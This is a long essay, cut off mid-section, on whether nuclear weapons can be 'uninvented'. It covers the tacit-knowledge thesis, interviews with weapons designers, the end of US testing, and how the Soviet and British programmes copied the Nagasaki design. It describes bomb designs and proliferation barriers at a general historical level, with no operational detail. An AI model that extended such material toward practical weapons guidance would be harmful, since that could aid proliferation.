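# Can nuclear weapons be uninvented? Tacit knowledge, disarmament and surviving know-how

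## What it would mean to uninvent the bomb

Many people argue that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented because people will always know how to make them. The United States exploded the first one in July 1945, and several other states have built their own since. If every government dismantled its arsenal tomorrow, the physics would still be in libraries, so on this view disarmament could only be temporary. Most people who use this argument want to keep the weapons, but some want to get rid of them and draw a different conclusion from it.

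The fullest statement of the view that the bomb cannot be uninvented comes from an opponent of nuclear weapons, the American writer Jonathan Schell (1982). In *The Fate of the Earth*, he imagined a council with the power to do anything necessary to save humanity from nuclear extinction. The council first destroys all the weapons, but warring nations might rebuild them within months. It then destroys the factories that make the weapons, and then the factories that make those factories, which destroys a considerable part of the world economy. Schell thought that people could still rebuild everything within a few decades at most. Finally, the council burns the blueprints and technical manuals, but engineers redraw them. Schell wrote that "Science is a tide that can only rise," and the council fails because humanity knows the basic laws of physics.

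Schell's evidence for this permanence is that several scientists often make the same discovery independently, while there is no record of several poets independently writing the same poem. Matter is always there for a fresh look, so physicists would probably find a lost law again. That is persuasive about laws of nature. It is much less persuasive about the blueprints and manuals, which Schell dismisses in half a sentence as easy to redraw, and a good deal of the later dispute is about that half-sentence. His own conclusion was that disarmament would fail unless a global political settlement came with it. (In *The Abolition*, two years later, he proposed that states could deter one another without weapons, by their ability to rebuild them.)

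Margaret Thatcher, then the British prime minister, drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise. At a banquet in the Kremlin on 30 March 1987, she told Mikhail Gorbachev that "the knowledge of how to make them cannot be erased". She said that conventional weapons had never been enough to deter war, whereas nuclear weapons had deterred both nuclear and conventional war in Europe. She argued that unless East and West trusted each other far more, a world without nuclear weapons would be less stable and more dangerous. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Thatcher Tries to Ease Distrust on Space Arms*, Gorbachev replied that he found it alarming that the West still claimed nuclear deterrence was the only way to avert war.

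The premise persisted after the Cold War. On 12 February 1997, Walter Slocombe, the US Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, told a Senate subcommittee that nuclear weapons and the technical knowledge behind them "cannot be disinvented" (Slocombe 1997, *The Future of Nuclear Deterrence*). He was arguing against abolition as a near-term goal, though he accepted it as an ultimate one. If all the nuclear powers disarmed and two of them later fell into a grave crisis, he argued, each government would have to consider whether to start a secret weapons programme before the other did.

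This is a better argument than the claim about knowledge, because it depends on something researchers can investigate. Such a race makes sense only if rebuilding is fast and easy to hide. If rebuilding took twenty years and showed up on satellite pictures, then even a government whose physicists remembered how to make a bomb would gain little by starting in a crisis.

### Four things the word can mean

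Someone who talks about uninventing the bomb may have any of these in mind:

- no nuclear weapons exist anywhere;
- nobody knows the physics behind them;
- nobody has the working skill to design and build them;
- rebuilding them is so slow that other states can see it happening and stop it.

Many governments say they want a world without nuclear weapons. The UK government (2025) affirmed that goal at the UN Disarmament Commission, and in the same statement promised to keep its own deterrent for as long as the global security situation makes one necessary. The UK government's *The UK's nuclear deterrent* describes gradual multilateral disarmament as the only way to reach the goal. Others reject the goal itself. The Spectator's editorial *Nuclear Inevitability* (1987) called the pursuit of complete disarmament "as dangerous as it is futile". Even if every state disarmed, this would be a weak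 kind of uninvention, because a former nuclear state might rebuild its arsenal within a year.

No one seriously argues that the physics could be forgotten. Even the best-known critics of the "cannot be uninvented" claim, the Edinburgh sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, concede this. They wrote in a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that the contents of nuclear physics textbooks will not vanish short of a social catastrophe. Schell saw no way to remove the knowledge except by removing the people who have it.

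*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if weapons design stops and nobody trains a new generation of designers, working skill will be lost and the bomb will be uninvented in an "important (though qualified) sense". Christopher Ford, then a fellow of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, came to a similar view in a 2010 paper, quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, on whether disarmed states could deter each other by their ability to rearm. Ford wrote that Schell may be right that nobody can erase "the knowledge", but that there are many different levels of knowledge of weapons design. Some of the experts he interviewed doubted that a workforce with no experience of the present American warheads could rebuild them quickly and reliably.

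Some writers also defend the goal of making rebuilding slow and visible. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) defines irreversibility as the degree to which disarmament is slow, costly and visible to undo. To increase it, governments would have to take apart the whole weapons complex, meaning the laboratories, plants, materials, people and institutions that make and maintain the weapons. "Having the bomb" is then also a matter of degree. An essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences compares asking whether a state has the bomb with asking whether Switzerland has an army: not really, but it could have one tomorrow if it decided today. The useful answer about a nuclear state is therefore how many weapons its government could produce, and how soon. Schell similarly imagined a clock showing how long humanity could be sure of surviving. If states destroyed all their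 weapons, he wrote, the clock would show the time needed to manufacture them again.

Losing the skill to build nuclear weapons is different from slowing their rebuilding, although the first contributes to the second. A state might keep all its designers and still need many years to rearm because it has no uranium or plutonium. Another might have lost its designers decades ago and still build a crude weapon fairly soon, because it has the material in storage and its engineers learn quickly. Slocombe's race depends on the speed of rebuilding, so evidence about lost skill bears on his argument only to the extent that the loss slows rebuilding.

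### Knowledge that people cannot write down

The case for uninvention rests on a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. MacKenzie (1996), writing with Spinardi in *Knowing Machines*, defines explicit knowledge as information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store, copy and pass on in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has fully put into words, and perhaps nobody can. Their example is riding a bicycle, which most adults can do but almost none could explain. Parents teach it by running alongside rather than by handing over a list of instructions.

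The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist in mid-twentieth-century Britain, who summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Michael Dennis recounts in *The Less Apparent Component*, an article in a CIA journal, that Polanyi had political reasons for the idea. He feared that states were taking control of science in Nazi Germany and Stalin's Russia, and perhaps in Britain too, through the advocates of central planning. If research depended on a personal skill that no ministry could possess, then only working scientists were fit to run it. Later historians and sociologists used the concept mostly without its politics.

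In 1974, the British sociologist Harry Collins provided what became the standard example of tacit knowledge. He studied laboratories that were trying to copy the TEA laser, then a new type of gas laser, using published descriptions. The groups that built a working laser had almost always visited a group that already had one. Dennis describes a similar pattern with the cyclotron, an early atom-smashing machine that Ernest Lawrence invented at Berkeley. Lawrence's group published many papers on it, but builders elsewhere often could not get one to work without one of his students. Even the physicist Merle Tuve, an outstanding experimenter, brought in a Berkeley graduate when he wanted a cyclotron in Washington.

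These cases show that a visit or a new colleague makes copying far more likely to succeed, but they do not show that people without such help can never succeed. The builders of the first TEA laser had nobody to visit, and neither had Lawrence. As Dennis points out, the first bomb designers also started with no tacit knowledge of bombs and acquired it on the job, while drawing on skills from older fields. Many of the young American physicists, for example, had learned electronics as radio amateurs, soldering their own sets.

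The loss of tacit knowledge therefore has fairly modest but still important implications. Explicit knowledge survives as long as somebody keeps the copies. Skill decays without practice, and it dies out if its holders retire before teaching anyone. People can recreate it, but MacKenzie argues that they lack sufficient instructions to follow, so the second time is not necessarily easier than the first. His example is the chipping of flint tools. Some archaeologists believe they have recovered this Stone Age skill through experiment, but they have no sure way of telling whether they chip flint as the original toolmakers did.

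A task can also come to require less skill over time. The polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories where a technician had "golden hands". Now laboratories buy a machine for it, and users need only learn to operate the machine. Dennis sees this as a general pattern, in which equipment makers build the old skill into the hardware. If the same thing happens to the trades behind a weapons programme, a state that rearms in fifty years may need less of the lost skill than earlier states did. Overall, Dennis estimates that a lack of tacit knowledge probably will not stop a secret bomb programme. It will cause more early failures, raise the cost and lengthen the schedule, which will give other governments time to notice and act.

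### What a bomb programme needs

How much of the ability to make nuclear weapons could be lost depends on what that ability consists of. In general terms, a state needs fissile material, a design, precision manufacturing and an organisation to coordinate the work.

Fissile material is the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains a bomb's chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. Producing it takes a large industry, and in MacKenzie's account, control over the material has been the most prominent barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. If people forgot how to build the bomb, existing stocks of the material would remain, since neither metal decays appreciably within a human lifetime.

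There are two basic designs for a fission bomb, or atomic bomb. In the gun type, a propellant shoots one piece of fissile material into another, and together they are enough for a runaway chain reaction. The bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima worked this way. In the implosion type, a surrounding shell of high explosive squeezes a fissile core, called the pit, until it is dense enough for the same reaction. The first test device and the Nagasaki bomb were of this type, as are most modern fission weapons.

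A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and can be many times more powerful than a fission bomb. A fission bomb, the "primary", goes off first and sets off the fusion stage, the "secondary", so a state that cannot make a fission bomb cannot make a hydrogen bomb of any ordinary design either. The core of the primary is also called a pit.

General designs for the bomb have been public for decades. Building a working bomb from them takes metallurgy, explosives, electronics and machining, and those who planned the first bomb badly underestimated that work. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought the bomb would be easy to build once there was enough plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory, in the autumn of 1942, provided for 43 people, including five secretaries.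 Less than three years later, its technical staff numbered around 3,000. Part of that growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on site, so the figures exaggerate the error, but MacKenzie attributes the growth mainly to practical problems that had looked simple beforehand. Even the gun, which the physicists had expected to get more or less ready-made from the military, needed its own design.

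Work on that scale needs managers and political backing as well as scientists. The US Army gave the wartime project to General Leslie Groves, who had just built the Pentagon, and Dennis thinks he was an inspired choice for that reason. Such an organisation can break up even if its former members all still know their own jobs.

### The argument from uselessness

Ward Wilson, an American writer on nuclear weapons, and others answer the claim that the bomb "cannot be uninvented" by arguing that technologies disappear when people stop finding them useful, even if the knowledge survives. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, ran an essay making a similar argument after the film *Oppenheimer* came out. Its examples include the high-wheeled bicycle, the Stanley steam car (more than ten thousand sold between 1897 and 1927) and the hand mortar, a seventeenth-century gun for firing grenades.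 A soldier had to light the fuse and push the grenade down the barrel before he could shoot, and the grenade sometimes exploded there. Armies gave up hand mortars because they had little use for them, not because anyone had banned them or forgotten how to make them.

This seems logically right, since knowing how to make a weapon does not mean that states will always bother to make it. That does not settle whether nuclear weapons belong on the list with the hand mortar. The essay argues that they have never been very useful, except to the people who make careers out of them, and that deterrence is bound to fail one day.

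The states that own nuclear weapons do not accept that they are useless. The UK government's *UK Nuclear Deterrent National Endeavour* (2026) states that they prevent the most extreme acts of aggression, which nothing else can counter. A commentator in *Prospect* notes that the superpowers kept the peace in Europe during the Cold War while their clients often fought each other elsewhere, and takes this as a strong sign that fear of mutual annihilation helped. This evidence is suggestive at best, since nobody can rerun the Cold War without the bomb. But the argument from uselessness depends on convincing these governments, and at present they are not convinced.

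The bomb is also harder to abandon than the technologies in these examples. A cyclist who gave up his high-wheeler lost nothing if his neighbour kept one. But Slocombe told the senators that the United States would have to keep a nuclear force as long as any other nuclear power refused to disarm. Other governments can reason in the same way, so they would have to lose interest in the bomb more or less together.

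They could also regain it. A competent workshop could probably build a steam car today by working from surviving cars and drawings, if anyone wanted one. If states gave up their nuclear weapons as useless and one of them later changed its mind, the time it needed to rebuild them would depend on the material, plants and skilled people it still had.

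## What weapons designers say about their own skill

MacKenzie and Spinardi start from the premise that designing and making nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge. Because such knowledge dies out without practice and new people to learn it, they suggest that it might vanish if all design and production stopped for about two generations. Anyone who then wanted nuclear weapons would, in a sense, have to reinvent them.

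Someone who says that the bomb cannot be uninvented is in effect denying that weapons design needs unwritten skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that if explicit knowledge were enough to build a bomb, there would be little reason to doubt this usual view, so most of their paper is about whether such skill is needed. Some of their evidence comes from the wartime project and some from later programmes in other countries, but the most direct evidence comes from the designers themselves.

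Between 1989 and 1991, the two sociologists interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories. Most had worked at Los Alamos or at Livermore, the Californian laboratory that became America's second centre for weapons design in 1952. The interviewees included Edward Teller, the former Los Alamos director Harold Agnew, and several specialists in the computing used in weapons design. Neither sociologist had or sought a security clearance, so they asked how designers worked and avoided the features of particular weapons.

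### Why the codes needed judgement

By the late 1980s there were reasons to think that unwritten skill no longer mattered much. Some laboratory staff found weapons design routine and even dull. Designers had always had access to the world's fastest computers, and they simulated explosions with programs called codes, which were typically 100,000 to a million lines long.

Nobody doubted the basic physics in these codes, but it was hard to work out what that physics implied for a particular weapon, in which many processes affect each other at once. One designer told MacKenzie and Spinardi that you could not even write down all the relevant equations, much less solve them. By one estimate from the interviews, the codes explained 95 percent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only 50 percent.

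The designers were least sure about a hydrogen bomb's primary, especially "boosting". In a boosted weapon, a small amount of gas undergoes fusion as the bomb begins to explode, which intensifies the chain reaction. Boosting is hard to simulate, and it is hard to study in a laboratory because the fusion begins only once the fission explosion is under way. If boosting falls short, the primary may fail to ignite the secondary, and the explosion will be many times weaker than planned.

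Designers adjusted their computer codes to fit the results of nuclear tests. They did not use a new code until it could reproduce the results of earlier tests. Even then, they thought a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield (the energy the explosion released) came within 25 percent of it.

Tests left a lot unexplained too. The explosion destroyed nearby sensors almost immediately, and a bomb with instruments in the places designers most wanted to measure would not have worked. Designers mostly saw the combined result, which several different models might explain equally well, and sometimes a computer code gave the right answer without anyone knowing why.

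The designers said they filled these gaps with judgement. An experienced designer had a feel for which parts of a code to trust and which approximations to make. He could also estimate how a weapon's performance would change with temperature, age or small variations in manufacture. The laboratories could not test for all these effects because each test was so expensive.

One of the designers interviewed tried to put the craft into a classified textbook but gave up because, he said, the subject was "too dynamic". He may have meant that nobody could put the knowledge into words, or that the field was changing too quickly for a book to keep up. If he meant the second, a textbook would become easier to write once design had stopped.

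Interviewees said that even a new designer with a background in the relevant physics needed five years to become useful, and might need ten to be fully trained. Young designers learned by working alongside senior ones, who reviewed their simulations and their interpretations of test results. The reviews could be harsh. A Livermore designer told Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who studied the laboratory, that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached a nuclear test, and that he had seen men cry over how theirs were received.

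Few people had this training. One interviewee said that the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. Another counted about seventy in the same period, forty at Livermore and thirty at Los Alamos, presumably because the two men had different ideas of who counted as a designer.

The interviewees also described unwritten skill in the factories. Documentation was never exact enough to guarantee an identical weapon, and production workers learned to make up for what the specifications left out. If a part arrived with a nick or scratch, the plant could ask the designers whether it mattered. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers handled 150 to 200 of these requests a month for each weapon system.

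### Reasons to doubt them

The designers had a motive to say that their craft depended on judgement and that judgement depended on tests, because this was a convenient argument for more tests. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, Livermore's main product was nuclear tests, since other sites manufactured the weapons. When pressure for a test ban grew in the late 1980s, the laboratory insisted that nobody could be sure of ageing weapons without testing them. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that some of the testimony was part of this campaign against a ban, and that some of it might be the self-justification of an elite whose jobs were at risk.

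Neither the minority of laboratory staff who supported a test ban nor the computing specialists denied that tacit knowledge mattered. Some of the computing specialists gave cogent reasons for thinking the computer codes inadequate, though they might have been expected to defend them.

Ray Kidder, a veteran Livermore designer whom they interviewed, was the laboratory's one public dissenter on testing, according to the Institute for Advanced Study. He wrote a report for Congress arguing that the stockpile could stay reliable without tests. But his proposal relied partly on the judgement of experienced designers, so he agreed with his colleagues that the country needed such people.

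These replies have some force, but less than they first seem to. Laura McNamara, an anthropologist who worked at Los Alamos, points out that since the 1950s both sides of the test-ban debate had relied on the premise that skill needs testing (McNamara (2006), *TRUTH is Generated HERE*). Supporters of a ban thought it would slow the arms race by limiting the ability to develop new weapons. Opponents thought it would erode the expertise behind existing ones. Because the premise was useful to both sides, their agreement on it is weaker evidence than agreement between opponents usually is.

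An episode from the Cold War provided a real check on the designers' confidence. In 1958 the United States began a voluntary pause in testing that lasted three years. Older interviewees told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people in the laboratories started to believe their calculations, especially after some senior staff had left.

When testing resumed, an underground test showed that the designers' models had severely underestimated how much the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, harms the performance of ageing boosted weapons. The result cast doubt on many of the weapons in the arsenal. Within three years without tests, experienced designers had become confident in a mistaken prediction. The error concerned the reliability of boosted weapons. Nobody had forgotten how to build a bomb, and those involved believe they now understand the effect of tritium decay.

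A bigger problem with the interviews than the designers' motives is that their experience was mostly with very sophisticated weapons. The armed forces wanted as much explosive power as possible from a small, light warhead, and the two laboratories competed to provide it. This pushed designs "near the cliff", as some designers put it, where a slight change in conditions could make the primary fail to ignite the secondary. Everyone involved agreed that such designs need experienced judgement.

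A basic weapon has wider margins for error if it can be large and heavy. One source in the paper calls much of the physics "quite forgiving", so the need for judgement is more open to dispute. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that all but their oldest interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons, and that this experience may not generalise to simple ones. They therefore turn to the history of other countries, such as the Soviet Union and Britain, which both struggled to copy an American bomb. Their case about simple weapons depends much more on that history than on the interviews.

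### Three reasons not to overstate the thesis

MacKenzie and Spinardi also give three reasons why the loss of tacit knowledge might not force a state to reinvent the bomb from scratch.

A state that rearmed in the future would already know that a bomb can be built. Until 1945 the German and Soviet governments were not convinced that a bomb was feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union moved almost at once from a modest research effort to an all-out programme. A rearming state would also know that both uranium and plutonium bombs had worked, so it could concentrate on one of them, whereas the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme, had to pursue both.

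People in other industries would also keep some relevant skills. Staff in the nuclear power industry handle and machine fissile materials, and reactor designers predict how neutrons behave with a similar mixture of theory, experiment and simulation. Specialists in conventional explosives know how to shape a blast wave, which is useful in anti-tank weapons, mining and diamond manufacture. Unless a disarmed world also gave up all these industries, a new weapons programme could recruit from them.

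Finally, a crude bomb might need much less skill than the bombs that states have built. Every well-documented programme since 1945 treated its first bomb as a step towards a more advanced arsenal. Each also spent so much on producing fissile material that it had no reason to economise on design. A group that obtained the material without having to produce it might accept a far cruder and less predictable bomb.

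In the 1970s Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, warned that anyone with fissile material could make a workable weapon from readily available equipment and knowledge. Teller dismissed as a myth the idea of secretly building one in a garage. Taylor later co-wrote a more cautious analysis, which still concluded that a terrorist group might succeed but placed more emphasis on the specialists and practical experience it would need. As far as anyone knows, no such group has tried, and MacKenzie and Spinardi say they cannot rule out that one could succeed.

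These concessions change the thesis considerably. It originally held that there is no reason in principle why rediscovering a lost skill should be easier than discovering it the first time. But knowing that the bomb works and having reactor engineers to hire are good practical reasons to expect rediscovery to be easier. The authors claimed in The Independent that rebuilding after disarmament would be "much harder than commonly thought", which could be true even if it were much easier than the Manhattan Project.

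MacKenzie and Spinardi's remaining claim is that the need for tacit knowledge acts like friction, slowing things down and perhaps steadying an otherwise unstable situation. They expect that after a long enough break, even a state with full records of its old programme would need considerable effort to rebuild. If it also had to produce new fissile material, other governments with good intelligence services might find out before it finished. They therefore think that deliberate uninvention would require strict control of fissile material, and that governments would have to stop believing the weapons served their interests.

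This version is much easier to defend, and it addresses Slocombe's worry about a secret race to rearm. How well it answers him depends on how long the delay would be, and the interviews provide no estimate. The authors say their evidence does not support any conclusion of the form "it takes so many months or years to design a nuclear weapon".

### What happened after the last test

The end of US nuclear testing soon provided a partial trial of the thesis. The United States conducted its last nuclear test, Divider, on 23 September 1992. Martz (2014) recounts that Los Alamos, which had previously designed weapons for the stockpile, would now maintain the existing ones without testing, the tool its designers had relied on most.

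The government replaced testing with stockpile stewardship, which maintains warheads through simulation, inspection and non-nuclear experiments. By 2006 the laboratories received several billion dollars a year through the program, according to McNamara. In return, they had to certify every year that each of the seven weapon types in the stockpile still worked.

Many of the designers were worried. When Los Alamos gathered 22 of its leading current and retired members in 1993 to discuss its future, one said that there would be no shortage of people willing to certify weapons that nobody had tested. The participants raised the possibility that the United States should give up its ability to design and certify weapons if it could not test them. MacKenzie and Spinardi found no dissent in the record. Designers who wanted testing back had an obvious reason to stress the dangers of going without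 it, but this was an unusually drastic thing to say about their own profession.

Los Alamos also lost more than 400 scientists and engineers from 1993 to 1996, while hiring about 115. McNamara arrived in 1997 as a doctoral student and spent six years there as an observer and researcher. Some of the staff joked to her that they were dinosaurs. A senior engineer worried that younger colleagues could not carry out a test if asked, and wanted to know how anthropologists save a dying culture.

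The laboratories tried to keep the knowledge by collecting old drawings, memos and computer files, and by recording veterans on video. McNamara doubts that this preserves much. A document from a test made sense to the people preparing that test, but a later reader may not know what to do with it. She watched a retired scientist, who told her "This is all in my head," annotate data from the 1980s because someone without test experience might not realise what had affected the data's quality.

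They also began to train newcomers more formally. In the late 1990s, a group of Los Alamos designers set up a two-year classified programme called TITANS, in which new designers wrote a thesis and defended it before senior colleagues. Sandia, the laboratory that does much of the engineering for American warheads, had about a dozen junior engineers spend a year learning how its work connected the weapons designers with the armed forces.

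Gusterson (2005) divides this training into "charismatic", "routine" and "virtual" periods, and calls the pattern a pedagogy of diminishing returns. Training became longer and more formal while the chance to practise on real explosions disappeared. Problems in the virtual period included interpreting test data from the 1950s and 1960s with modern physics, and converting old codes for a new kind of supercomputer. People who solve these difficult problems clearly learn something about weapons, but the work is different from designing a bomb and finding out whether it explodes.

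A senior Los Alamos designer, whom McNamara calls Robert, said that lawyers have a bar exam and doctors have medical boards, but weapons designers had only ever had nuclear tests. Now that testing had ended, he wondered who would certify the next generation of experts. A thesis committee can do some of this as long as its members have test experience. Eventually, neither the examiners nor the designers they examine will have seen their own designs tested.

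### Did the skill disappear?

McNamara nevertheless thinks events did not go the way MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined. Nearly fifteen years after the last test, many of the most experienced people had left, but she found the American weapons programmes "remarkably healthy". Nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the deterrent. The laboratories were recruiting more people than she might have expected, and Congress was considering a new warhead that the laboratories intended to certify without a nuclear test.

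McNamara argues that a community's knowledge survives for social as well as technical reasons. Recruits at Los Alamos learned that the country's security depended on them, and many came to believe it. In the TITANS lectures, veterans mixed the physics with stories about brilliant successes and embarrassing failures, which helped newcomers see themselves as part of the same tradition. Most of the Los Alamos designers she observed did not find stewardship boring, unlike some people Gusterson had met at Livermore.

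This counts against the expectation that the end of testing would finish off the weapons laboratories, but it is weaker evidence about skill. McNamara is describing the confidence that other people have in the weapons experts and that the experts have in themselves. Both were high during the pause that began in 1958, and then a test exposed the mistake about tritium. Since 1992 there has been no test to show whether anyone has made a similar mistake. The laboratories have far better computers and experiments than they had in 1958, which should make errors less likely, but it is hard to say how much less likely without nuclear tests, which are the only complete check.

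The American experience is also a much milder test than the thesis requires. MacKenzie and Spinardi predicted that skill would be lost if design stopped *and* nobody trained new designers, but the United States kept its laboratories open, funded them generously and trained new designers continuously. If skill survived under those conditions, that would be little evidence that it would survive in a world that had closed the laboratories, whereas even a partial loss would strengthen the thesis.

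Benjamin Sims, who worked at Los Alamos, made a different criticism in 2007. He argued that the relevant knowledge is spread over many specialties, that coordinating them is itself a skill, and that skills changed under stockpile stewardship rather than vanishing.

McNamara's account of a nuclear test supports him on coordination. Preparing a test could take several years, and a very complicated one could involve hundreds of people, including physicists, machinists, drillers, crane operators and electricians. She says no single person ever understood everything about how to conduct a test. Tests were frequent, and people learned their part by taking on more responsibility from one to the next.

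If Sims is right, fifty or eighty designers are too small a group to look at. A great designer's retirement matters less when hundreds of colleagues hold other parts of the knowledge. But their ability to coordinate can fade if they haven't recently had to combine what they know. The United States might therefore be good at refurbishing warheads, which it does regularly, but out of practice at testing them.

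His point that skills change also makes "uninvention" harder to identify. A designer who has spent twenty years on simulations and refurbishment has plenty of tacit knowledge, including some that designers in the 1970s lacked. That knowledge may be wrong for designing a new weapon near the cliff, but it may be more than enough for a simpler one.

### The last designers who learned by testing

More than thirty years have passed since Divider, and judging by the designers' own figures on training, few of the people who learned by testing can still be at work. If it took ten years to train a designer fully, the last people to finish before testing ended must have started in about 1982. Someone who was 27 then would be 71 in 2026. A designer who started at the same age in 1987 and had just become useful in 1992 would be 66. A few people work to that age or beyond, and retired designers can still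 give advice, but people who never designed a tested weapon must by now be doing most of the work and much of the teaching.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, says that the infrastructure behind US warheads has not been fully operational since 1989, when the government began to close sites, move their work elsewhere and extend the lives of old warheads instead of replacing them. This claim concerns factories as much as people, and designers can keep working while a plant is idle. But MacKenzie and Spinardi's thesis was about a break in both design and production, and on this account production has been interrupted more seriously than design.

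They suggested that tacit knowledge might vanish after about two generations. Counting from 1992, that would be around the middle of this century, but the count does not really apply because the laboratories have gone on working with the weapons. So the American record so far is compatible with the thesis but does not confirm it.

The interviews are good evidence that a modern American warhead depended on judgement its designers had not written down, because people with different views on testing said so and could explain why. But the interviews cannot settle, even in principle, whether a simple bomb also depends on such judgement. Nearly all of these people had spent their careers trying to make warheads smaller, lighter and more efficient. They know better than anyone what can go wrong, but most of them have never had to find out how much of their skill a beginner would need to build a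 crude bomb.

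## How later nuclear programmes fared with earlier designs

Some countries that built the bomb after the United States started with a proven design. Their history is a rough test of whether written knowledge is enough. If it is, these programmes should have taken much less time than the one that invented the design, and their bombs should match the original. If unwritten skill matters too, the later teams should have had to redo much of the earlier work, and their bombs may differ from the ones they set out to copy.

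### What took the time at Los Alamos

The planners of the wartime laboratory provided for a few dozen people, but it ended the war with a technical staff of about 3,000. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had also underestimated the work. In May 1942 he wrote that three experienced physicists, and perhaps as many younger ones, could probably solve the theoretical problems. According to MacKenzie, the idea of the bomb was already essentially in place by April 1943, when the physicist Robert Serber gave the first recruits five lectures on the basic physics, but the first test was still more than two years away.

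Some of the trouble in those two years came from incomplete knowledge of the physics. In the spring of 1944 the laboratory learned that plutonium made in a reactor gives off stray neutrons at a much higher rate than the tiny samples it had studied. A gun-type plutonium bomb would probably have fizzled, exploding early and weakly. The laboratory abandoned that design in July, and colleagues had to talk Oppenheimer out of resigning.

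That left implosion, which depends on how materials flow under extreme pressure, a subject the nuclear physicists knew less well. Their early work on it was too formal and mathematical, and most of the simple intuitions that gave them a real understanding reportedly came from talking to Geoffrey Taylor, a very experienced British specialist in fluid flow. Implosion also required explosives to be cast more precisely than any army or mining company had ever needed, and the laboratory's researchers went through more than 20,000 castings in eighteen months.

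Taylor's help seems to be a good example of tacit knowledge, but engineering difficulties don't always show that tacit knowledge was needed. Physicists who knew little about metallurgy or explosives may simply have needed what specialists in those fields had already written down. MacKenzie admits this possibility. He thinks the historical evidence favours unwritten skill, but the historians he relies on were not studying that question. The later programmes are more informative because some of them had written records of much of what Los Alamos had learned.

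The dates below are approximate and come from MacKenzie. The last column counts from each country's first atomic test.

| Country | Start | First atomic test | Years taken | Tried to copy an earlier bomb? | Significant contact with earlier designers? | Years to first hydrogen bomb test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No | 7 (1952) |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Yes | No | 4 (1953) |
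| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes | 5 (1957) |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known | No | 8 (1968) |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | None known | No | 3 (1967) |

None of the later programmes was as quick as the first, which counts against the view that a proven design is all a state needs. But the dates also fit poorly with the view that a lack of unwritten skill was the main obstacle. If it had been, Britain should have been faster than the Soviet Union and France, because it had people who had worked at Los Alamos. Instead it took longer than the Soviet Union, which had only stolen papers, and about as long as France, which had no design to copy and nobody who had worked on one. The durations must therefore depend heavily on other things, and what each team spent its time doing is better evidence than how long it took.

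### The Soviet Union: a description without the designers

In June 1945, Klaus Fuchs met a courier for Soviet intelligence in Santa Fe and handed over his attempt at a full description of the plutonium bomb that the Americans would use at Nagasaki that August. It included measurements and a detailed diagram. Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British mission at Los Alamos, knew the design because he had worked on the bomb's core.

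Later that year, Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, and a few trusted colleagues received Fuchs's material. They were already working on their own design, but decided it would be safer to copy one that had worked. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, Stalin gave the project top priority, and Khariton had studied explosions during the war. But no one from Los Alamos joined them, and they took slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original.

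The Soviet Union, devastated by the war, spent much of that time building an entire atomic industry and training people to run it, neither of which a bomb design could have supplied. This work alone could account for most of the four years, so the length of the project is weak evidence of how hard it was to follow Fuchs's instructions.

The team's problems with the bomb itself are more telling. When Khariton asked for 70 people to staff the first Soviet weapons design centre, Arzamas-16, someone asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. The physicists proved to be amateurs at mass production, and in 1948 the government made General N. L. Dukhov, an experienced mechanical engineer, Khariton's deputy in charge of engineering. Another senior engineer took over the electrical system. Even with the espionage material, Soviet chemical engineers had to work out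 for themselves how to make large explosive charges of uniform quality, and then test them at length. Khariton recalled that his staff "had to do all the same calculations and experiments" as the Americans.

He had an obvious reason to say so, because it credited the achievement to Soviet scientists rather than to spies. Some of the repeated work may also have been checking rather than rediscovery. A team working from a spy's papers cannot easily ask him what he meant, and it would be reckless to risk several years of plutonium production on a diagram that might contain mistakes.

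The papers saved the Soviet team some work. Together with the Smyth Report, the US government's official history of the American project, published in 1945, they gave the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel and to concentrate on plutonium first. The people who built the Soviet bomb said it was "very close" to the American one, with "minor differences".

The Soviet team copied a bomb from a written description, which rules out any strong claim that bomb-making skill can only pass from person to person. The team learned from the description what to build and which dead ends to avoid, but had to work out the manufacturing on its own.

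### Britain: veterans without the records

Unlike the Soviet Union, Britain had the advantage that more than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles. They included Taylor; Rudolf Peierls, whose 1940 memorandum with Otto Frisch had helped show that a bomb was feasible; and James Tuck, who first suggested the shaped explosive charges for implosion. Fuchs also returned to Britain and worked on its bomb until the authorities discovered his spying.

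The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended American collaboration, and the British had left their written records at Los Alamos. When Britain began its own project in 1947, it also decided to copy the Nagasaki bomb. British veterans of Los Alamos helped compile a working manual from memory, hoping it would spare the country "all the laborious Los Alamos work". Fuchs was the most useful of them. His memory of the work was outstanding because he had been reporting it to Moscow, and he was the only one who had taken papers with him.

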